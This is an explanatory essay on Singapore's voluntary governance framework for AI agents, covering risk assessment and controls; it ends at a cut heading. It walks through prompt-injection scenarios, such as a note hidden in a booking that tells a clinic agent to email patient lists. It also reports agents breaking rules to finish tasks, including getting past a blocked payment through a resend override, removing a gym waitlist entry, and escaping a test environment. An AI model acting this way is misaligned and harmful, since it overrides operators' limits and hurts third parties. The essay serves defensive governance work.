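# Safeguards for AI Agents in Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

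## What the framework is and which agents and risks it covers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI agents. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for Singapore's telecommunications, media and digital industries. An agent is software that uses a generative AI model to plan and take actions over several steps to reach a goal its user has set. For example, a chatbot can explain how to get a refund, while an agent can look up the order, check it against the refund policy and send the money back. The agent can also make mistakes, such as sending the wrong amount to the wrong person.

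Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched version 1.0 of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) calls it the first in the world to give enterprises a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA had borrowed some of the framework's central concepts from an earlier World Economic Forum paper, so the claim makes most sense if it means the first from a government. The current text is version 1.5, released on 20 May 2026 and updated by IMDA on 5 June. It is written for deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, whether they built or bought them. The guidance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that deployers remain legally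 accountable for what their agents do.

The framework builds on Singapore's earlier AI guidance. Singapore first published a Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and updated it in 2020, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It covers "traditional" AI, which sorts, scores or predicts. A later framework for generative AI has nine dimensions, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The agentic framework has four: assessing the risks and limiting them in advance, holding people accountable for what agents do, putting technical controls in place, and helping end users to use agents responsibly. These run from planning a deployment to its daily use, but IMDA describes them as a cycle. An organisation that spots an anomaly while monitoring an agent should return to its risk assessment and, if necessary, tighten the agent's limits.

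### The parts of an agent

IMDA acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. The framework focuses on agents built around a generative model, usually a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more text). It leaves out software agents that follow fixed rules, which have existed for decades. Any application of a generative model includes the model itself, instructions that define its role and limits, and a memory that holds information from earlier exchanges or other sources. Planning, tools and protocols turn the application into an agent.

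A clinic might use an agent to manage its appointments. When a patient writes that she needs to move Tuesday's check-up, the model receives the clinic's instructions, her message and any information about her in the agent's memory. It produces a plan to find the booking, look for free slots, offer one and change the booking. Then it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search of next week's calendar. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model produces its next call. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops without finishing it. The model can affect the outside world only through tools, which is why so many of the framework's safeguards apply to tool use.

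Protocols standardise these connections. The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools and data through servers. If the clinic's calendar supplier runs an MCP server, any agent that supports the protocol can use the calendar without custom code. Google's Agent2Agent Protocol standardises messages between agents. IMDA also points to newer protocols in version 1.5, from OpenAI, Alipay and Google, for agents that shop and pay.

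The same cycle leaves agents open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. Search results, web pages and emails reach the model as text, just as the clinic's instructions do, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's commands from those a stranger has hidden in a document. The result may be an embarrassing reply from a chatbot, but an agent may also send a patient's file to the person who planted the text.

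Version 1.5 adds two components of an agent to the six listed in version 1.0. The first is controls, of which IMDA names three types. Access controls limit what an agent may see, use or change. Guardrails check its behaviour before, during or after an action, for example by looking for unsafe instructions or for steps that seem inconsistent with the user's intent. Human approvals make the agent wait for a person to approve an action. The second new component is logging and monitoring, which records actions, decisions and interactions so that people can find faults and establish who was responsible. Version 1.0 also recommended these safeguards, but it treated them as things to build around an agent, while version 1.5 treats them as components that an agent usually has.

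### Several agents together

Organisations often split a job among several agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute that IMDA cites, gives the example of hiring a new employee. The HR agent that processes the hire has to coordinate with IT agents that provide access and finance agents that set up payroll. Departments automate their own work first and connect their agents later.

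IMDA describes three ways to arrange multiple agents. In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. PwC Singapore drafts sections of internal reports this way, using three agents in a mostly fixed order and returning to earlier steps when the draft needs more material. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates several specialists and calls on each as if it were a tool. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another as needed. A sequence suits a well-defined procedure, while a swarm may suit an open-ended inquiry with several lines to pursue. Many real systems mix these patterns.

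In version 1.0, IMDA justified multi-agent systems by their performance, since specialised agents can work in parallel. In version 1.5, it added a safety reason: a deployer can give each specialist only a few tools and permissions, while a single agent doing the whole job would need all of them. This benefit has to be weighed against the new kinds of failure that extra agents introduce.

### Action-space and autonomy

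Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in what they can do, and IMDA describes this difference in terms of action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on the tools it has and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

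An agent's action-space depends on which systems its tools can access and whether it can only read from them or also write to them. Some tools work only inside a sandbox, a sealed environment where code can run without affecting anything else. Others can access the organisation's own databases or services run by outsiders. Computer-use agents are the extreme case because their main tool is a computer with a browser. They can click, scroll and type to reach almost anything a person could, so a deployer cannot list their possible actions by listing their tools.

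IMDA illustrates how the two aspects combine with an agent for software engineering:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with approval at each step, along a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

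The agent in the lower left cell works without supervision but can do little damage, because it cannot change anything or send anything out. A deployer that wants to save its engineers' time can therefore give an agent autonomy while limiting its action-space, or give it a powerful tool and have a person approve each use.

An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved. Instructions can range from a detailed standard operating procedure (SOP) with a fixed sequence of steps to a request that the agent use its own judgement. Human involvement has four levels, which IMDA adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. At the first level ("agent proposes, human operates"), a person reviews and approves every action. At the second ("agent and human collaborate"), the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as paying a supplier,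 and the person can pause it or take over at any time. At the third ("agent operates, human approves"), the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after a failure, such as when a payment exceeds a preset amount. At the fourth ("agent operates, human observes"), the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

These levels describe how an agent is designed to work, but its behaviour can differ from the design. If a model fails to follow the SOP in its instructions, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its deployer intended. Approvals also become a weaker check when reviewers come to trust a system that has worked well so far, a tendency known as automation bias.

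### How agents fail, and the harm that follows

IMDA considers most risks of agents familiar. Agents inherit the existing vulnerabilities of software and, because they run on language models, are also prone to hallucination (confident output with no basis in fact), bias, data leakage and prompt injection. In agents, these faults can appear at new points in the process. An agent that hallucinates while planning produces a plan that cannot achieve the task. One that misreads the request, which IMDA calls semantic misalignment, produces a workable plan for something the user did not want. Over a long task, an agent can also drift away from a plan that was sound at the start. When using tools, it may call one that does not exist, choose the wrong one, or give the right one the wrong input. Protocols add further weak points, such as an untrusted MCP server containing code that steals the user's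 data.

Both versions list the same five harmful outcomes:

- **Erroneous actions.** An agent books a medical appointment on the wrong date, and the patient's health may suffer for it.
- **Unauthorised actions.** An agent goes ahead with something that company policy required it to refer to a person.
- **Biased or unfair actions.** An agent that helps with procurement favours some vendors over others without good reason.
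- **Data breaches.** An agent reveals sensitive information, either because an attacker exploited it or because it failed to recognise the information as sensitive. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports a case from Canada in which Meta's Muse agent gave out the home address of a seller on Facebook Marketplace and arranged for a buyer to turn up there without the seller's knowledge.
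- **Disruption to connected systems.** An agent deletes the code of a live product, or sends another system more requests than it can handle.

The categories overlap. For example, the Canadian case was a data breach, but the visit the agent arranged was arguably also an unauthorised action. The list is useful for reminding someone assessing a deployment what to consider, but it would be a poor way to count incidents.

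Two features of agents make all five outcomes worse. Agents act so fast that the people or systems overseeing them may not catch an unauthorised action before it does damage. Errors also cascade, because each step builds on the last. In IMDA's example, an agent in a supply chain hallucinates an inventory figure, and orders placed in later steps are far too large or too small as a result.

### Risks from several agents at once

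With more agents, an error can spread to more places, and the data they share exists in more copies. Agents that work together often pass one another context, memory and half-finished results, so sensitive material can end up in a log or with a less secure agent. IMDA then lists problems more specific to groups of agents, but notes that researchers are still studying how far these differ in kind from single-agent problems.

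Miscoordination occurs when agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently and work towards different ends. Conflict occurs when each agent does its own job properly but their jobs conflict. For example, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Collusion occurs when agents appear to coordinate though nobody told them to. Pricing agents at rival companies might watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones, an effect economists have already studied in simpler pricing algorithms. Agent sprawl occurs when an organisation keeps creating agents without central management, until it has trouble establishing where they came from and the older ones no longer communicate well with the newer ones.

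Testing each agent separately will miss much of the risk that arises when agents interact. As Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Part of the reason is the number of possible combinations. If each of five agents can respond to a situation in four ways, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, but testing each agent alone covers only 20 responses and none of the interactions.

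Reid and colleagues identify six ways in which a group of agents can fail, and IMDA's list covers only some of them. Both lists include cascading failures and, in substance, poor communication and clashing objectives. Two others have no clear counterpart in the framework. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses and fail together on the same input. With "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. The omission matters because one of the safeguards IMDA recommends is having agents monitor other agents, and a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may well have the same blind spot.

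Reid and colleagues also restricted themselves to agents controlled by a single organisation. IMDA warns that outcomes become harder to test once agents cross organisational boundaries, since a deployer usually cannot inspect another company's system. A follow-up by the Gradient Institute examines this problem. According to the Australian government's summary in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. Guidance that addresses deployers one at a time is of limited use against such failures.

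### What version 1.5 changed

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. The four dimensions didn't change, but the document grew from under 30 pages to 53. Much of the growth comes from 15 case studies. One is IMDA's own, on how to deploy OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released with limited security controls. Most of the others describe what companies and public agencies did with their own agents. They are useful as worked examples, but few include measurements of whether a safeguard prevented anything.

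The section on risks changed most in substance. Version 1.0 had two short entries on system-level risks, covering cascading errors and unpredictable outcomes. Version 1.5 adds collusion and agent sprawl. The risk assessment now also covers how complex a system is and whether an outside party provides or operates the agent. IMDA added ways to detect automation bias in human oversight, such as tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. It also added advice on when to prefer fixed rules enforced by software over instructions to the model, and on reviewing changes to a system before they take effect. In its advice on training, IMDA now warns that staff may forget how to do a critical process by hand and be unable to carry it out when the agent is unavailable.

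The framework seems likely to be revised again. In October 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks to account for increasingly autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

### Agents that are neither mistaken nor misused

Nearly all the causes of unintended behaviour listed in the framework are errors (hallucination, misreading and drift), attacks (prompt injection and malicious servers) or poor coordination among agents. IMDA says little about the possibility that an agent knowingly pursues a goal its operators did not set. Some passages are relevant to it. The definition of an unauthorised action covers anything outside an agent's permitted scope, whatever the cause, and IMDA warns in its advice on oversight that a model's written reasoning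 may not faithfully explain its actions. However, IMDA does not discuss why an agent might conceal what it is doing.

Reid and colleagues made a similar choice because, in July 2025, they judged that most risks to organisations came from models that were not capable enough, and that strategic deception was a lesser concern for the time being. They advised practitioners to follow research into scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. Treating deception as a lesser concern was defensible for a company installing its first agents in 2025, but that priority quickly became outdated.

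In October 2026 IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, drew attention to recent reports of agents behaving in unintended ways. In one case Chee describes, an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. In July OpenAI had disclosed a far more serious case, in which its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task.

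The gym case is minor, but it is hard to classify as error, attack or poor coordination. As far as the account shows, the agent understood its task, nobody had tampered with it, and it was not working with other agents. It was pursuing the user's goal rather than one of its own, but by unauthorised means. The agent found a way through a barrier, and that changes what a deployer needs from its safeguards. An access rule that blocks a tool call works regardless of why the agent made the call, as long as the agent cannot get around the rule. Asking an agent to check its plan against its instructions, or reading the reasons it logs, works only if the agent is not trying to evade the check.

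## Deciding which tasks an agent should be given

As a first safeguard, IMDA asks organisations to weigh what could go wrong if an agent did a task against the benefits before they build or buy anything. Sometimes they should decide not to use an agent. In version 1.5, IMDA added that a deterministic workflow, meaning ordinary software that takes the same steps every time, may suit some tasks better. For example, a company doesn't need software that plans in order to send a reminder whenever an invoice is thirty days late.

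IMDA treats risk as a function of the likelihood that something goes wrong and the impact if it does. An agent that books meeting rooms may make a mistake every week that wastes a few minutes, while one that pays suppliers may make one mistake a year and lose a large sum. A better model would reduce the number of wrong payments but not the size of each one. The deployer has to reduce impact separately, mostly by limiting what the agent can access.

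### The risk factors

IMDA lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood, and says the list is not exhaustive. Eight of the ten date from version 1.0.

| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | Change in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error | Summarises internal meetings | Executes financial transactions | Also considers how many business processes rely on the agent, and how critical they are |
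| Impact | Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data | Adds memory that persists between sessions |
| Impact | External systems | Uses only sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to outside services | None |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reads data; has a few set tools | Changes data; can operate a whole computer | None of substance |
| Impact | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation | Adds actions that create obligations, such as a contract or sale |
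| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows an SOP | Chooses every step itself | None |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Lists action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests | None |
| Likelihood | Exposure to outside systems | Reads a knowledge base that a trusted team maintains | Reads the open web | None |
| Likelihood | Third-party operation | In-house agent, fully visible to the deployer | Vendor's agent with limited transparency | New factor |
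| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents that decide together or hand over tasks | New factor |

External systems appear under both headings because an agent may leak data through them or overload them with requests, and may read data from them that contains a prompt injection.

The two new factors, use of a vendor's agent and system complexity, are harder to classify. A deployer that uses a vendor's agent loses the ability to see how it works, so its estimate of how likely mistakes are becomes less certain. Treating that uncertainty as extra risk is a sensible precaution, even though a vendor's agent does not necessarily make more mistakes than an in-house one and a specialist supplier may well build a better one. System complexity overlaps with other factors on the list. IMDA notes that a system can become complex because it combines difficult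 tasks with a lot of autonomy, so a deployer that scored every factor and added up the scores would count some of the same risk twice.

### Why long tasks go wrong more often

IMDA includes the number of steps under task complexity but gives no figures. To illustrate why the number matters, suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets all *N* steps right is then *p*ᴺ. If *p* is 99%, the chance of at least one error is about 18% on a 20-step task and 63% on a 100-step task. To keep that chance below 5% on the 20-step task, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

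The steps in a real agent's task aren't independent of each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats *p*ᴺ as only a baseline, because an agent can recover from an error and dependence between steps can make the true success rate much higher or lower.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption directly by giving 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading from a database. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model passed. Models did worse on longer chains, but their pass rate on the long chains was still 33 percentage points higher than the independent-error formula predicted. Part of that gap may come from the test's design, since successful runs on these chains took a median of 14 calls and so did not require doing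 all 20 subtasks one by one. In 77% of the failures, the agent left the system in the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering its answer.

Other evidence suggests that one error makes the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. A manual review found a similar pattern in roughly 20% of failed runs on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. These shares are rough because judging which steps are correct is partly subjective.

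Such clustering changes what the 18% figure means. With a 1% error rate, a hundred 20-step runs contain 20 errors on average, whether or not the errors are independent. Independent errors would affect about 18 of the runs. If errors came in groups of four, only five runs would go wrong, each of them badly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern in which runs tend to go well or derail completely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. A deployer that looks only at an agent's average success rate would miss this pattern.

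The formula also leaves out recovery. If an agent notices that a search has failed and repeats it, the error has no consequence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models success on long tasks as depending mainly on how often the agent detects its errors and recovers from them. It cites evidence from 2,518 recorded runs, in which agents seldom noticed their own errors and frequently did not recover after the first one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes a further difficulty, that an earlier error may not be visible in the record of the run. Whether anyone would notice a mistake halfway through a task may therefore matter as much as the number of steps. IMDA does not list this among its likelihood factors, though much of its advice on oversight is about it.

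### Threat modelling and taint tracing

Error rates are a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who look for the one step that will fail. IMDA therefore recommends threat modelling, in which the deployer works out the specific sequences of actions an attacker might take. Common threats to agents include memory poisoning (planting false information in what the agent stores), tool misuse and privilege compromise (abusing the agent's permissions). A clinic learns more from a detailed scenario than from noting that someone might hack its appointments agent. For example, an attacker might book under a false name and hide an instruction in the notes field, which the agent then reads while preparing the next day's reminders.

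Taint tracing helps find such scenarios. The deployer maps every workflow, marks the points where untrusted data enters, and follows that data through the system. At the clinic, a patient's message is untrusted. Once the model reads it, the model's output is untrusted too, because the message may have contained a prompt injection. If the agent saves a summary to its memory, the summary may affect what it does for a different patient a week later. The deployer then looks for places where untrusted data reaches a tool that can do damage, such as one that emails patient records. A tool that only searches for free slots is fairly harmless. The clinic could remove the email tool, restrict the addresses it can send to, or require a person's approval.

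In a system built on language models, the method marks almost everything as untrusted, because nearly every output comes from a model that has processed outside data. The map is then most useful for showing which tools an attacker could reach. It is also only as complete as the deployer's knowledge of the system, which is a problem with computer-use agents, whose possible actions nobody can list, and with vendors' agents that the deployer cannot inspect.

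For instructions on both methods, IMDA refers deployers to an addendum on agentic AI from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which supplements CSA's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. According to CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the addendum covers how to map workflows to find points an attacker could exploit, and which controls to apply at each stage of development. Its worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

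The addendum is now final, although a line on CSA's page still describes it as released for consultation. CSA consulted the public from 22 October to 31 December 2025, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that CSA announced the final text on 17 June 2026. Version 1.5 of the framework also links to the draft, because IMDA last updated the framework twelve days before the final text came out. The addendum's measures are voluntary, like the framework's.

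A threat model can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. In a parliamentary reply on 5 May, MDDI (2026) told organisations to revisit their cybersecurity risk assessments, because AI can now find vulnerabilities within hours, when this once took expert teams weeks.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The fullest example of a risk assessment in the framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software to businesses. Dayos replaced ServiceNow, the system it used for internal IT requests, with an agent built on its own product, Hero. Before launching the agent, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. It used the scores to sort the types of request into three tiers.

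Tier 1 consists of password resets, access requests and questions about request status, which together make up 60% of tickets. Dayos rated these low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until it can close the ticket. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores biweekly.

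Tier 2 covers 30%, including failed connections between systems and changes to the company's list of accounting codes. For these, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes up a proposed fix. An engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out.

The remaining 10% are in Tier 3, which covers security changes, permission changes and the release of software to live systems. The agent does not perform any of these, but Dayos says it will reconsider for particular actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection are proven in practice.

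The approach has a clear advantage over a single verdict on whether an IT agent is safe, because it can let the same agent work alone on some tasks and keep it away from others. The third question also addresses unnoticed errors. However, none of the three questions covers how likely the agent is to make a mistake, which is half of IMDA's definition of risk.

Some of the tier assignments are also debatable. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes in Tier 3, although granting access often means changing a permission. Dayos can withdraw access the agent gave to the wrong person, but it cannot undo what that person has already read or copied. The confirmation step offers little protection, because an impostor who asks for a password reset will also confirm it. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. If it mistook a Tier 3 ticket for a Tier 1 ticket, it could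 skip the human approval, and the audit might not find the mistake until days later.

All the figures are the company's own. Dayos says it retired the old system in 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year, and it repeats both figures in a press release carried by CIO Dive (2026). A later announcement, *Dayos Releases Athena* (Alvinology, 2026), reports that the agent now resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously, whereas the earlier 60% was Tier 1's share of all tickets. If both are true, the agent resolves only about 36% of all tickets on its own. The framework's case study gives no error rate, so it is better evidence of how to sort tasks than of whether sorting them prevents harm.

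### The risk that remains

Some risk remains however carefully a deployer chooses tasks and limits the agent. IMDA calls this residual risk and, in both versions of the framework, advises organisations to evaluate it and decide whether they can accept it.

That requires some idea of how well the safeguards work. Suppose a person reviews each run of the 20-step task, which has an 18% chance of error, before it takes effect. If the reviewer catches four faulty runs in five, about 3.6% of all runs still go wrong. If the reviewer catches only half, 9% do. A deployer that has never measured what share of faulty runs its reviewers catch cannot know which figure is closer to its own.

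An organisation may also accept risks that other people bear. Dayos mostly bears the risk of errors in its own IT tickets, but a clinic accepts risk on behalf of its patients. In the Australian gym case, the person who lost a place on the waitlist had no say in the decision to use an agent. IMDA's advice on residual risk does not mention people outside the organisation, although they may be the most affected.

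### Factors without thresholds

IMDA does not weight its factors or set a level of risk above which a deployer should not use an agent. Two banks could assess the same agent, reach opposite decisions and both say they had followed the framework. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that the framework does not sort risk into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal levels, as the EU AI Act does. IMDA instead classifies kinds of harm, which helps a deployer see what could go wrong but not decide when the risk is too high.

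The main argument against a single error threshold is that tolerance for error differs by sector. An error rate that is acceptable at an IT helpdesk might be unacceptable in a hospital pharmacy, so a single threshold would be too strict for the helpdesk or too lax for the pharmacy. Numerical weights would also suggest too much precision, because the factors overlap. Sector regulators are better placed to set firmer expectations, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore has begun to do so. According to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026), agents used in areas such as wealth management could soon face more safety checks before they carry out a task.

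Companies can also classify agents by their own criteria. The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, data access and amount of human oversight. Lower-level agents get a light review, and mid-level agents get an impact assessment. The company's enterprise architecture reviewers examine higher-level agents, with testing where appropriate.

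This is a good argument against a single national threshold, but it doesn't explain why IMDA gives organisations no method for setting their own. MSD has 75,000 employees and can design a governance system, but a small firm in a sector with no guidance on agents has to invent its own scoring, as Dayos did. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a more structured method, developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The method starts from what an agent can do, such as run code or modify files, and links each source of risk to specific harms and technical controls.

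IMDA is firmer in one case study, on OpenClaw, which advises against using the assistant in its default form in mission-critical environments, including systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. IMDA could write more rules of this kind for actions that hardly any organisation should leave to an unsupervised agent, without first settling how much error each sector can tolerate. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported in October that the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous. To introduce them, it would have to decide which uses count as high-risk.

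## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Once a deployer has chosen a task for an agent, IMDA advises building limits into the design. The main rule in version 1.5 is to prefer system-level controls, which use software outside the model to enforce limits, over prompt-layer controls, which are instructions the model may fail to follow. To keep an agent from using a tool, a deployer should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. If the agent has to follow a procedure, the deployer should build the steps into the software.

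Version 1.0 contained many of the same limits but did not rank system-level limits against prompt-layer ones. In January, IMDA's examples of technical controls were tool guardrails and "plan reflections", in which an agent checks its own plan. In the corresponding passage of version 1.5, IMDA names access controls instead. It adds that users tend to define prompt-layer limits inconsistently, while a deployer can define a system-level limit once and enforce it for everyone. In its OpenClaw case study, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit in its prompt.

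### One tool call under each kind of control

For example, suppose an attacker hides a note in a booking, telling the clinic's appointments agent to email the attacker tomorrow's patient list. The clinic's only safeguard is a line in the agent's instructions that forbids sending out patient records.

When the agent prepares the next day's reminders, the model reads the note along with the clinic's instructions. Its training makes it likely, but not certain, to ignore the note. If the model calls the email tool with the attacker's address, the software sends the email without any further check, as it does for every well-formed call.

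A system-level control puts a check between the model and the clinic's email server. The note may still cause the model to produce the same call, but the check compares the call with the clinic's rules, discards it, records the attempt and returns an error message, so the patient list is not sent, whatever the reason for the call.

How well the check works depends on its rule. If the clinic allowed emails to anyone with an appointment, the attack would succeed, because the attacker has one. A better rule would allow an email to contain only the recipient's own details. Better still, the clinic could replace the general email tool with one that takes a booking number and sends a fixed reminder, so the agent would have no way to attach a patient list.

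### How often agents break instructions

The case for system-level controls depends partly on how often agents disregard instructions. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces, using 97 scenarios in which an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by paying out a research grant that lacked a required signature. Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to.

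The researchers then put the agents under pressure by telling them not to stop until the work was done and sending them back up to six times if they stopped early. Violation rates rose to 8.5% for rules from the user and 43.6% for rules in documents. The agents rarely broke rules because they didn't know them. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's text before it first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning. A company that gives an agent its staff handbook and expects it to comply may therefore have an even weaker safeguard than an instruction in the prompt.

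Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7%. The test included no proprietary models. Every scenario with a rule forced the agent to choose between following the rule and completing the task, so the rates show how agents behave in such conflicts, which should be much less common in ordinary work.

The same experiment shows how a system-level control can fail. In the grant task, the payment tool blocked the release of the money without the second signature. The agent tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, and the tool blocked that too. After the software sent the agent back to work, the agent released the money through an option reserved for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. In 52 of the 178 violations that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the agent used an exception of this kind after the normal route was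 blocked, which made this the most common path to a violation. If the agent can use the override itself, the block again depends on the agent's restraint, so a deployer should give the override to a person or remove it.

Obeying an attacker's instructions is a different failure from breaking the operator's rules to finish a task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Every model was vulnerable. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger,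 so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this type, not as the frequency of successful attacks in practice.

An attack's success also depends on where the agent works and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. On a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An attacker can send a clinic many booking requests, so a deployer should ask vendors for attack success rates over repeated attempts.

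Later models do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. In a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agentic safety. These results weaken the argument that instructions are hopeless as a safeguard, at least for the best models. But even if the 129 scenarios are typical of real attacks, the result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. An access rule is easier to verify, because a deployer can read it to see what it blocks instead of relying on a sample of the model's behaviour.

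### Harms that fixed rules define poorly

IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, where it says model-based safeguards can be the most effective. Software can easily check whether a payment exceeds $500, but no list of forbidden words will catch every abusive or dangerous message. A typical model-based safeguard is a second model that reads a message or proposed action and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Ordinary software then blocks anything that scores too high. The second model may misjudge a message, but this filter is stronger than an instruction to the agent to police itself, because the agent cannot simply ignore the result.

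Filters also stop legitimate work. Suppose the clinic receives 10,000 messages a month, ten of them malicious. If its filter catches 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will stop nine attacks and about 100 harmless messages, so more than nine in ten of the messages it stops will be harmless. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also delay more patients.

The exception also covers limits that models handle badly. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports tests of eight models in simulated economic settings. The models broke explicit rules at rates from 2.7% to 54.6%, and privacy limits, which required judgement about what to use or disclose, at rates from 17.7% to 41.7%. GLM-5 broke explicit rules least often and privacy limits most often. A filter built on a similar model may have the same difficulty, although checking one message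 is probably easier than protecting privacy throughout a whole job. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

Other rules are simple to state but depend on facts the agent cannot see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files is for HR and management only, but neither its name nor its location shows this. In a test with 60 risky cases of this general kind, each of five models broke company policy in 54 to 59 cases. Wu and Gong conclude that the main obstacle is often missing information rather than poor reasoning.

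Wu and Gong also built a check outside the model that can read records of people, documents and permissions. It treats each tool call as a proposed change to those records, applies the change to a copy and blocks the call if the result breaks a rule. The check judged 93.0% of runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a content-only filter. Wu and Gong designed both the test and the check, and gave the check the relevant facts, so it would probably do worse on a real company's incomplete records. Still, the comparison suggests that deployers need accurate data about who may see what before they can enforce even a clear rule.

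### Least privilege

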